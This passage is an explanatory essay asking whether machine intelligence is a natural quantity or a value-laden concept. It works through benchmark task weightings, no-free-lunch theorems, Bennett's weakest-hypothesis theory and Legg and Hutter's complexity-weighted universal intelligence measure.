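# Is machine intelligence a natural quantity or a value-laden concept?

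## Why does a measure of intelligence need a weighting of tasks?

Machine intelligence is the ability of artificial systems to learn, reason, solve problems and reach goals. Researchers have proposed many definitions and tests of it, but no definition is generally accepted. In most tests, a system attempts a number of tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and a formula combines the scores into one number. The formula must give each task a weight, which is how much the task counts towards that number. Some researchers think that nature or mathematics can determine the weights, which would make intelligence a natural quantity, somewhat like temperature. Others think that the concept of intelligence already contains judgements about what is worth doing well, and that the weights should reflect those judgements.

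*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the problem to the first modern intelligence test, devised by the French psychologist Alfred Binet in 1905. Binet gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and naming parts of the body. David Wechsler later objected that such tests relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put deaf people and second-language speakers at a disadvantage. He included non-verbal problems in his own test, so a deaf person could score higher on it than on Binet's without having learned anything new.

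### Tasks, weights and composite scores

A *task* here is a situation with a rule for scoring how well a system does in it. In the formal literature, this is called an "environment" that returns rewards. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player who keeps count and adapts can do better. With some ingenuity, almost any exam, puzzle or job can be described this way.

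The scoring rule already involves a decision about how long to run the test, because which system is better at a task can depend on it. Suppose that one system earns 0.9 points a round from the start, while another earns only 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores and then 1.0 a round from then on. The first system leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

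A *weighting* gives each task a non-negative share, and the shares add up to at most one. A *composite score* is the weighted average of a system's scores:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the system's score on the first task, w₁ is that task's share, and so on. A university uses this kind of formula when it counts coursework for 40% of the final mark and the exam for 60%. Leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero, so every finite test has a weighting, even if its makers never thought about one. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, no choice of weights can rank it lower, but if each does better on some task, the weights can decide which ranks higher.

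### Two models that change places

Two of the strongest AI models of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, each beat the other on one of two tests. The first test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's earlier page, *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The second test, Humanity's Last Exam, is a collection of very hard academic questions. In the version that allows software tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%, according to the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

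Let w be the weight of ARC-AGI-3 in the composite score and 1 − w the weight of the exam. Astra is 32.54 points ahead on the games and 6.4 points behind on the exam, so the two models' composites are equal when 32.54w = 6.4(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.164. Opus 5 is therefore the "more intelligent" model only if the games count for less than roughly 16% of the composite; above that, Astra is.

| Weight on ARC-AGI-3 | Weight on Humanity's Last Exam | Astra | Opus 5 |
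|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 60.0 | 46.9 |

The two models change places under each set of scores below, but the exact crossing point is less certain because it depends on which scores are used. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, at the model's maximum reasoning effort. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The entry for Opus 5 does not list a harness, and ARC Prize had time to run that model only at "high" effort. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness, which moves the crossing point to about 21%. OpenAI lists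 Astra's 99.9% beside Opus 5's 30.2%, and those figures put the crossing point at about 8%. OpenAI also does not state where its exam figure for Opus 5 comes from.

The same thing can happen to a composite that people use. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many evaluations into one score. In OpenAI's table, which uses version 4.1.1 of the index, Opus 5 leads Astra by 63.1 to 61.2. On Artificial Analysis' comparison page, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, Astra leads by 53 to 51. Both models score at least eight points lower there than in the earlier table, presumably because the index had changed. Artificial Analysis lists ten evaluations in version 4.3.2, including Humanity's Last Exam but not ARC-AGI-3, so the games on which Astra had its large lead have a weight of zero.

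The example describes one point in time. By November 2026, several newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. When models all score about the same on a task, its weight hardly affects their order, and people argue instead about the tasks on which the models' scores still differ.

### What would count as a justification

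Test-makers choose weights for ordinary reasons, such as cost, habit and their own interests. To save money, an army that has to examine many recruits may settle for a written test, which gives no weight to anything it cannot test. As an example of habit, Legg and Hutter note that the modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests are similar because of their common ancestry. OpenAI's charter reflects the company's interests when it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", since a company that sells such systems would naturally care about that work.

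These can all be good reasons for using a test, but they don't apply to someone with a different budget, tradition or set of aims. A weighting is justified beyond convenience only if there is an argument for it that such a person ought to accept too. The argument might come from mathematics or physics, or from ethics or politics if it could show that certain abilities matter for reasons beyond what the tester happens to want. It wouldn't have to fix every weight exactly. In the two-test example, an argument that ARC-AGI-3 deserves at least a quarter of the total would be enough to put Astra ahead of Opus 5, even on the less favourable Standard figure.

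Temperature is the usual example of a scale that started as a convention and later gained a physical basis. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers and astronomers picked fixed points and divided the interval between them. Anders Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water, with a hundred equal steps in between. But a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at both fixed points will differ slightly in the middle, because the two liquids expand differently, and nothing in the convention makes either one right. The theory of heat engines provided a solution, because the efficiency of an ideal engine depends on the temperatures between which it runs and not on the substance inside it. From 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this fact to define temperature without reference to any particular liquid. In the form that physicists adopted, the ratio of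 two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat that it gives off at the other. This definition fixes the zero point and the ratios, and leaves only the size of the degree as a matter of choice.

Thermometers could also be checked against the direction of heat flow, and intelligence tests have no agreed equivalent. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees Celsius, so a water thermometer would rank a body at 1 degree as hotter than a body at 4. But if the two bodies touch, heat flows from the second to the first, which shows that the ranking is wrong. Two composites that rank Astra and Opus 5 differently disagree about order and not just spacing, as a water thermometer and a mercury one can. There is no agreed fact, independent of both composites, that would show one of them to be wrong. The history of temperature gives some hope that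 people will find one, but no guarantee. Officials have revised the decathlon's points table several times since 1912, and the current version still has no theory behind it comparable to the thermodynamics behind the kelvin.

### Short programs and thick concepts

Simplicity is one candidate for the missing fact. The mathematics of simplicity starts from the *universal computer*, a machine that can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. A laptop, for example, can imitate a pocket calculator, but not the reverse.

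The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer produce it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print "0" a trillion times. For a typical string from a trillion coin tosses, the shortest program is about as long as the string.

Program length depends on the machine, so the definition has to specify a *reference machine*. A program that prints a million digits of pi takes a few bits on a computer with a built-in command for them, but on other computers it also has to contain a method for calculating them. However, any universal computer can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. A program can also describe a computable task, so tasks have a complexity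 too. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, gives more weight to tasks with shorter programs.

The opposing side's main tool is the *thick concept*, an idea from moral philosophy. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling a prison guard cruel, for example, reports that he makes people suffer and condemns him for it. Calling him bad condemns him without saying what he did, which makes "bad" a thin concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) contrasts both kinds with purely descriptive concepts such as "red" and "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick concept" to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Philosophers also count practical terms such as "shrewd" as thick, and "shrewd" is close in meaning to "intelligent".

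### Two positions and three questions

Those who hope intelligence is a natural quantity want a measure that would apply to a dog, a chatbot or a kind of machine nobody has yet built, without asking whether it does the things people prize. Legg and Hutter base their measure on the theory of computation. All the general models of computation proposed so far have the same expressive power, which suggests that computation is not the product of a particular culture, so a weighting based on it could also be independent of culture. Legg and Hutter call their measure objective, but they admit that changing the reference machine used for the weighting can change how the measure ranks agents, and that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine. Others look for a natural measure in physics, or in the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest,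 which Charles Spearman took as a sign of a single general ability.

Others think the search rests on a mistake about what kind of concept intelligence is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, like health or well-being, and that nobody can draw its boundaries without judging which behaviour is desirable. According to the paper, researchers disagree about the definition because their values conflict, and more data will not resolve that conflict. The paper holds that values should shape the concept, but that hiding them is dangerous because a political choice then passes for a technical one. For example, someone who leaves physical work out of a definition of human-level AI has ranked mental work above it, whether or not they say so.

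The two sides often talk past each other, because "Is intelligence objective?" can mean at least three things.

Calling intelligence "value-laden" can mean that the word itself is evaluative. Even if it is, that doesn't settle where the weights come from. The word "poisonous" carries a warning, but how much arsenic kills a person is a fact of physiology.

Calling machine intelligence value-laden can mean that values set the weights of the tasks used to measure it. They could do so even if the word "intelligence" were neutral. "Consumer price index" is a neutral term, but statisticians weight rent and bread by what households spend on them, so the index depends on what people want and need.

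The question can also be whether the *score* is objective once someone has fixed the weights. The answer can be yes regardless of how one answers the other two questions. Two officials who apply the same points table to the same times and distances will get the same decathlon total. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, people can adopt a shared standard to make consistent comparisons without believing that it is the only real one. The standard has to include the testing conditions, because otherwise Astra will have two scores on the same games.

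*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier definitions for their "subjective choice of tasks". It offers an alternative meant to be objective, modelled on natural selection, which counts how many times a system fails before it finds the right answer. Two testers who count failures on the same task in the same way should agree, but their agreement doesn't settle which tasks to use. The definition measures intelligence "on the task", and its users may pick any task, from a narrow specialism to a broad mixture. If one system fails twice at proofs and forty times at driving, and another fails forty times at proofs and twice at driving, neither ranks higher overall without a weighting of the two tasks.

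## Can every task be counted equally?

If nobody can say why one task should count for more than another, the obvious solution is to give all tasks the same weight. This looks neutral, since equal weights don't reflect anyone's budget, tradition or aims. The list of tasks must be finite, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. But a finite list can still contain every possible task of a certain kind, and a well-known set of theorems describes what happens when it does.

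### No free lunch

Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, a and b. A learner sees the answer to a and has to guess the answer to b. There are four possible tasks of this kind, one for each way of answering the two questions. The learner has only four possible rules: repeat the answer to a, reverse it, always guess yes, or always guess no.

| Answer to a | Answer to b | Repeat | Reverse | Always yes | Always no |
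|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| no | no | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is right in two of the four tasks, so under equal weighting every rule has a composite score of one half. This is because the tasks come in pairs that share an answer to a and differ on b. In both tasks of a pair, the learner sees the same answer to a and makes the same guess about b, so it is right in exactly one of them. The argument works for any number of questions, because for each unseen question, every task has a partner that differs only in the answer to that question.

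Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner tastes six kinds and predicts whether each of the other two is tasty. Either one could be tasty or not, so there are four possible answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one answer, one right under two answers, and neither right under the fourth.

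These are small cases of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. David Wolpert published the theorems for learning in the 1990s, then proved similar ones with William Macready for search, the problem of finding the best option by trying one at a time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists who choose between the same learning methods. One tests the methods on data she has held back and uses the one that does best, a standard procedure called cross-validation. Her colleague runs the same tests and uses the method that does worst. They do equally well on new data when their results are averaged over all possible tasks. More generally, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), no method for sorting things into classes can beat random guessing on average over all probability distributions.

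Under this weighting, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and a tossed coin would all get the same composite score. Equal weighting is therefore neutral but useless for comparing systems. This result covers only questions that the learner hasn't seen, so a learner with a memory can still beat one without on repeated questions. It may also fail if the test penalizes some errors more than others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert argued in 1996 that equal weighting has a special status because it is the average case. For every unequal weighting that favours one algorithm, he reasoned, another favours its rival. But in 2020 Wolpert wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating equal weighting, and that he used it as a tool for proving other results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the 1996 argument because an average over weightings needs a weighting of its own, which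 would also have to be justified.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that equal weighting is itself an assumption, namely that nothing a learner has seen is any guide to what it hasn't seen. Someone who believed this would have no reason to expect bread to be nourishing tomorrow. Wolpert accepts that the problems people meet aren't spread evenly over all the possible ones, which is why some algorithms do better in practice. He asks for a formal justification of any particular uneven spread, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to give one for the even spread.

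### One task or three

Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose system P scores 90 at chess and 50 at translation, while system Q scores 60 and 85. If chess and translation are one task each, Q leads by 72.5 to 70. But if a tester counts openings, middlegames and endgames as three tasks, and each system plays all three equally well, P leads by 80 to about 66. Splitting translation into three languages puts Q back in front, and every task is still counted equally.

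Philosophers know this as the problem with the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes will have sides of 1 centimetre or less. Those cubes have volumes of up to 1 cubic centimetre, while the largest possible volume is 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth of the cubes will be that small. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that indifference can provide an objective starting point.

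The no-free-lunch theorems don't avoid this trouble by counting functions, even though a function is a definite mathematical object. One can also sort the four tasks in the table by how many of their answers are yes, which gives three classes: none, one and two. If each class gets a third of the weight, the two tasks in the middle class get a sixth each, and "repeat" scores two thirds while "reverse" scores one third. Learning from experience now works, although the tester has again treated all the possibilities equally.

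One could treat single functions as the smallest units, but their number depends on how finely the tester divides the questions. If the answer to b can differ between summer and winter, there are eight functions instead of four. The summer answer is then no guide to the winter answer if the eight are weighted equally, whereas it is a perfect guide under equal weighting of the original four, which all give b the same answer in both seasons.

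### The illusion of generality

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about whether any intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. For example, he said, people play chess badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

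According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted the part of the no-free-lunch argument that says any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he claimed that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are roughly such systems because they approximate Turing machines, the theoretical model of a universal computer. He was also impressed that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

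LeCun's point can be illustrated with tasks in which a system receives 60 yes/no inputs and has to give a yes/no answer. There are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of inputs, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, so specifying one task completely takes that many bits, one for each combination. A system with 10¹⁵ bits of memory (125 terabytes) can be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it can represent at most that many of the 2 to the power of 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible tasks. This is at most one in every N tasks, where N has about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ digits. With a thousand times as much memory, the share would still be vanishingly small.

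This doesn't refute Hassabis, because he allowed unlimited memory. A machine with 144 petabytes could store the whole table of answers for any one of these tasks. But almost all of the tables have no pattern, so someone would have to give the machine every answer, and it would only have to remember them. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, notes that any system can succeed by rote with enough data and memory. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he therefore measures intelligence by how little data a system needs.

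Unlimited resources also make Hassabis's standard too easy to meet. An old laptop with an endless supply of disks could run any program, including any learning program, so by that standard it would be as general as a brain.

The claim that such a system can *learn* anything computable is also doubtful. For any fixed program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence that the first program gets wrong every time, however much time and memory it has. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results of this kind, collected by the philosopher Gordon Belot, which don't depend on weighting tasks equally. Hassabis could reply that the same machine could run a different program that does predict the sequence. His claim is then true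 of a machine that can run whichever learning program suits the task, but not of any single learning program.

The calculation applies to any system with the same amount of memory, whether a person or a chess computer, so it doesn't show that people are unusually narrow either. The tiny share is a failing only if a patternless table of 10¹⁸ answers counts for as much as walking or reading, which nobody in the dispute believes.

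### "Important" tasks

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors returned to the subject in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they had confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, means adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither. They don't regard it as obvious that brains could compute anything even in principle, but even if brains could, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. People don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, seems good at chess only by comparison with other people.

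Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch argument against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a good objection to a definition that requires strong performance on every task, but Legg and Hutter's definition, which they criticize, does not require that. It uses a weighted average in which tasks with short programs count for more, so a system could do well by concentrating on the tasks with most of the weight.

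The paper proposes *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), instead of AGI, as the goal of AI research. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn tasks outside the human range "that have utility". The paper measures SAI by how fast the system learns. It argues that specialists will usually beat generalists, so the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry.

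The word "utility" is there to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but the authors say they haven't defined it. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and regard the choice between them as largely separate from their argument. This may be reasonable for a research goal, but a measure needs a definition. Like Zhan and colleagues' count of failures, speed of learning can't rank two systems when each is better at a different task. The authors reject some definitions of AGI because nobody could assess progress towards them, and SAI has a similar problem until someone decides how important each task is.

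### Bennett's weakest hypothesis

Bennett defends equal weighting as part of a broader theory. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he objects to treating an AI system as a software mind separate from its hardware. He calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett thinks no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that prefers simple explanations. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that its supposed optimality depends on the choice of reference machine. Bennett instead describes the system and its surroundings as parts of one environment.

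He then assumes that all tasks are equally probable, because the environment determines what exists but nothing in the environment makes one goal preferable to another, and any other distribution would imply that something did. That may be true of the environment, but it doesn't yield a distribution. Equal probabilities depend on how tasks are counted, and the environment doesn't determine whether chess and draughts, for example, are two tasks or one.

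Bennett's formal theory starts with a set of states of the environment. A *fact* is the set of states in which it holds. A *vocabulary* is a finite selection of facts, such as those a particular body or computer can register. A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold together. A *task* consists of some incomplete statements and the correct ways of completing them. A *policy* is a statement that limits which completions a system will choose. It is correct for a task if it allows all the correct completions and no others.

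The *weakness* of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. A weak statement leaves many possibilities open. Bennett recommends that a learner choose the weakest policy that fits its examples, whereas supporters of simplicity would choose the shortest. The shortest policy may not be the weakest, since "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, while a long statement may rule out almost nothing.

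Bennett's theorem seems to conflict with no free lunch, because under it one way of choosing policies beats the others even when all tasks are equally probable. Imagine a new situation with two possible completions, x and y. There are four possible tasks, since the correct completions may be x, y, both or neither. An open policy allows x and y, and a narrow policy allows only x. By Bennett's definition, the open policy is correct only when both completions are correct, and the narrow policy is correct only when x alone is. Each policy is therefore correct for one task out of four, so they tie, as no free lunch would suggest.

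In the proof in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), however, Bennett counts a task in a policy's favour whenever the policy allows every correct completion, even if it also allows wrong ones. The open policy then passes all four tasks and the narrow policy passes two. In general, if there are N new completions and a policy allows m of them, it passes 2ᵐ out of 2ᴺ tasks, so the weakest policy, which allows the most completions, passes the most tasks. Equal weighting favours one policy here only because this way of counting penalises a policy for excluding right answers but not for allowing wrong ones. A policy that allowed everything would pass every task, and only the requirement to fit past examples prevents a learner from choosing it.

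In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) says that he has renamed weakness "freedom" because people hated the old name. He says that his newer theorem concerns compatibility with future requirements and doesn't penalise extra outputs. He adds that measuring whether a policy's answers are exactly right would also require specifying which outputs are forbidden.

### The arithmetic experiment

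Bennett also tested the idea on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, with four bits of input followed by the four-bit result of an addition or a multiplication. There are sixteen such strings for each operation. A program took between 4 and 14 of them and found two logical rules that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. Each rule then had to fill in a missing bit in all sixteen strings. It succeeded only if the completions it allowed were exactly the correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

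| Operation | Examples seen | Success of weakest rule | Success of shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The 2023 paper correctly reports this as 110–500% *of* the shortest rule's rate, but Bennett later called it a "110 – 500% improvement", when the improvement was 10–400%. Both ends of the range come from trials with six examples, where success was rare. The success rates were 11% and 10% at the low end, a difference well within the margin of error, and 5% and 1% at the high end. The results with fourteen examples are more convincing.

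Since the rules had to be exactly right, the experiment suggests that weakness can help even when the scoring penalises wrong answers. But it provides little evidence about equal weighting, because addition and multiplication are very regular. If Bennett had chosen the output bits at random, as equal weighting of all functions would require, no rule would be expected to beat chance on unseen strings.

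### Who chooses the vocabulary?

Weakness depends on the vocabulary, just as the chess example depends on how the tester divides the game. Suppose a vocabulary contains the facts "animal", "plant", "dog", "cat" and "oak", and each thing is only one kind of animal or plant. Three statements contain "animal": "animal" alone, "animal" with "dog", and "animal" with "cat". Only two contain "plant", so "animal" is weaker. If a botanist adds "beech" and "ash", four statements contain "plant", and "plant" becomes the weaker one only because the vocabulary includes more kinds of tree.

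Bennett uses a similar argument against simplicity. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, a single fact could express any policy, and all policies would be equally short. Bennett concludes that complexity is an illusion created by vocabularies. Policies could still differ in weakness, because some leave more open than others. With finitely many states, a statement's weakness then depends only on how many states it holds in. But someone still has to decide what counts as one state. "Plant" holds in more states than "animal" if oaks, beeches and ashes count as three states, but in fewer if they count as one.

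Bennett's 2026 paper gives another example, in which a model faces several new questions and future tasks will require certain answers to be available. Bennett assumes that each question gets its own random set of required answers, with every non-empty set equally likely. He notes that drawing the requirements from a single pool of all question–answer pairs, also uniformly, can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are three questions with eight possible answers each. Model R allows eight answers to one question and one answer to each of the others, while model S allows three answers to every question. R is compatible with 255 combinations of requirements (255 × 1 × 1) and S with 343 (7 × 7 × 7), so S ranks higher under Bennett's assumption. But R allows ten question–answer pairs in total and S allows nine, so R ranks higher if all sets of pairs are equally likely.

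Bennett has an answer to part of this. In his theory, a vocabulary represents the distinctions that a particular body can make, and physics limits how many distinctions a bounded system can contain. This could give each system a natural way of dividing up tasks. But Bennett claims that the weakest policy is best only for a fixed vocabulary, and a dog and a chatbot have different bodies. To compare them, someone would have to choose one of their vocabularies or construct a common one, and that choice could decide which ranked higher.

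## Should simpler tasks count for more?

Legg and Hutter give more weight to tasks that a short program can describe. They start from an informal definition drawn from experts' definitions of human intelligence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. They leave memory, language and reasoning out of the definition because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has.

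### Universal intelligence

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it.

The *universal intelligence* of an agent π, for which Legg and Hutter use the Greek letter upsilon, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

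- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment in a set E. This set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
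- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, which is between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The set E leaves out environments that no computer could simulate, since most of those have no finite description and little structure to learn. It includes games of chance, such as flipping a fair coin, because a computer can calculate that heads has a probability of one half even though nobody can predict the result.

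One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two actions, up and down, that rewards the agent only for switching between them. The reward for a switch is a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, so the total can't exceed 1. Other environments may give most of their reward late. Because each environment has its own timetable, the tester doesn't have to choose one length for every test. A more common method is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but this limits how far ahead it is worth planning. With a factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps. Legg and Hutter reject any such limit because some task will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

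There are infinitely many environments, but the sum is still finite, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because Legg and Hutter measure programs on a *prefix machine*, on which no program is the beginning of another. Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and someone tosses a coin for each bit until the bits form a program. The chance of getting 0 is a half, 10 a quarter, and 110 and 111 an eighth each. An environment's weight is the chance of tossing its shortest program, and only one program can come up, so the weights can't add up to more than 1, however many environments there are.

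Suppose the shortest program for one environment is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 15 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the first environment counts 32 times as much. Agent P scores 0.60 in the 10-bit environment and 0.10 in the 15-bit one, while agent Q scores 0.57 and 1.00. In units of the smaller weight, P's total is 32 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 19.30 and Q's is 32 × 0.57 + 1.00 = 19.24. P ranks higher, although it is only slightly better in the simpler environment and far worse in the other.

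By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that records which actions have worked in which situations scores higher. AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, has the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check either.

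### The case for simplicity

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting mainly by *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Test-makers mark 58 as wrong because they expect an intelligent person to choose the simpler rule.

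Occam's razor can also lead to disaster. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes at that point. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think that yes is still the intelligent choice. They conclude that a test should reward using Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes fails, and that environments should therefore have weights that depend on their complexity.

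Complexity is different from difficulty here. An environment could be complex but very easy if it showed the agent an intricate world and gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

Another argument for the measure is that, unlike any finite test, it gives some weight to every computable task with bounded rewards. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to it, because its weights are unequal.

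But such wide coverage includes environments that nobody will ever meet. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, defends counting them with the example of a world chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic. The champion will almost certainly never play again, but Alexander still counts chess as part of the champion's intelligence, though he admits one could argue the opposite. Because other people do play chess and care about it, the example gives no reason to count a game that a random program defines and nobody will ever play.

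The remaining argument is that program length can be defined without mentioning people or their cultures. But it depends on the reference machine, so anyone who makes this argument has to justify choosing one machine over another.

### From hypotheses to tasks

Occam's razor is a principle about what to believe, and it isn't obvious why it should also determine how much success at a task should count. Probability could link the two. If 2^(−K(μ)) is the chance that an agent will find itself in environment μ, then universal intelligence is the reward the agent can expect before it knows anything about where it is. This would be a sensible way to compare agents that might be placed in any environment.

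But testers know a great deal about where their agents will be. AIXI starts with the simplicity weighting, then gives less weight to environments that fit badly with what it has observed. A tester who reasoned in the same way would use everything people have learned about the world. The up-and-down game would then lose nearly all of its weight, while conversations and staircases would gain a lot. Occam's razor therefore supports the original weights only for someone with no evidence. Legg and Hutter could reply that they want to measure how well an agent would cope with any world, not just this one. That is a reason to include many kinds of environment, but not to give the simple ones more weight.

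A test can check for Occam's razor without giving simple tasks more weight. The C-test, which the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, asks people to continue sequences of letters. One item is a, d, g, j, which has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Each item has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, so a person has to prefer simple explanations to do well. But the score adds up the results over a range of complexities without halving an item's value for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that the sequences don't respond to what the test-taker does, rather than how the items are weighted.

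Even if simple environments should count for more, Occam's razor doesn't determine how much more. Legg and Hutter halve the weight with each bit because a bit has two possible values. Dividing it by four would also favour simple explanations and keep the sum of the weights finite, but the 10-bit environment would then count 1,024 times as much as the 15-bit one, instead of 32 times.

### A test made of random programs

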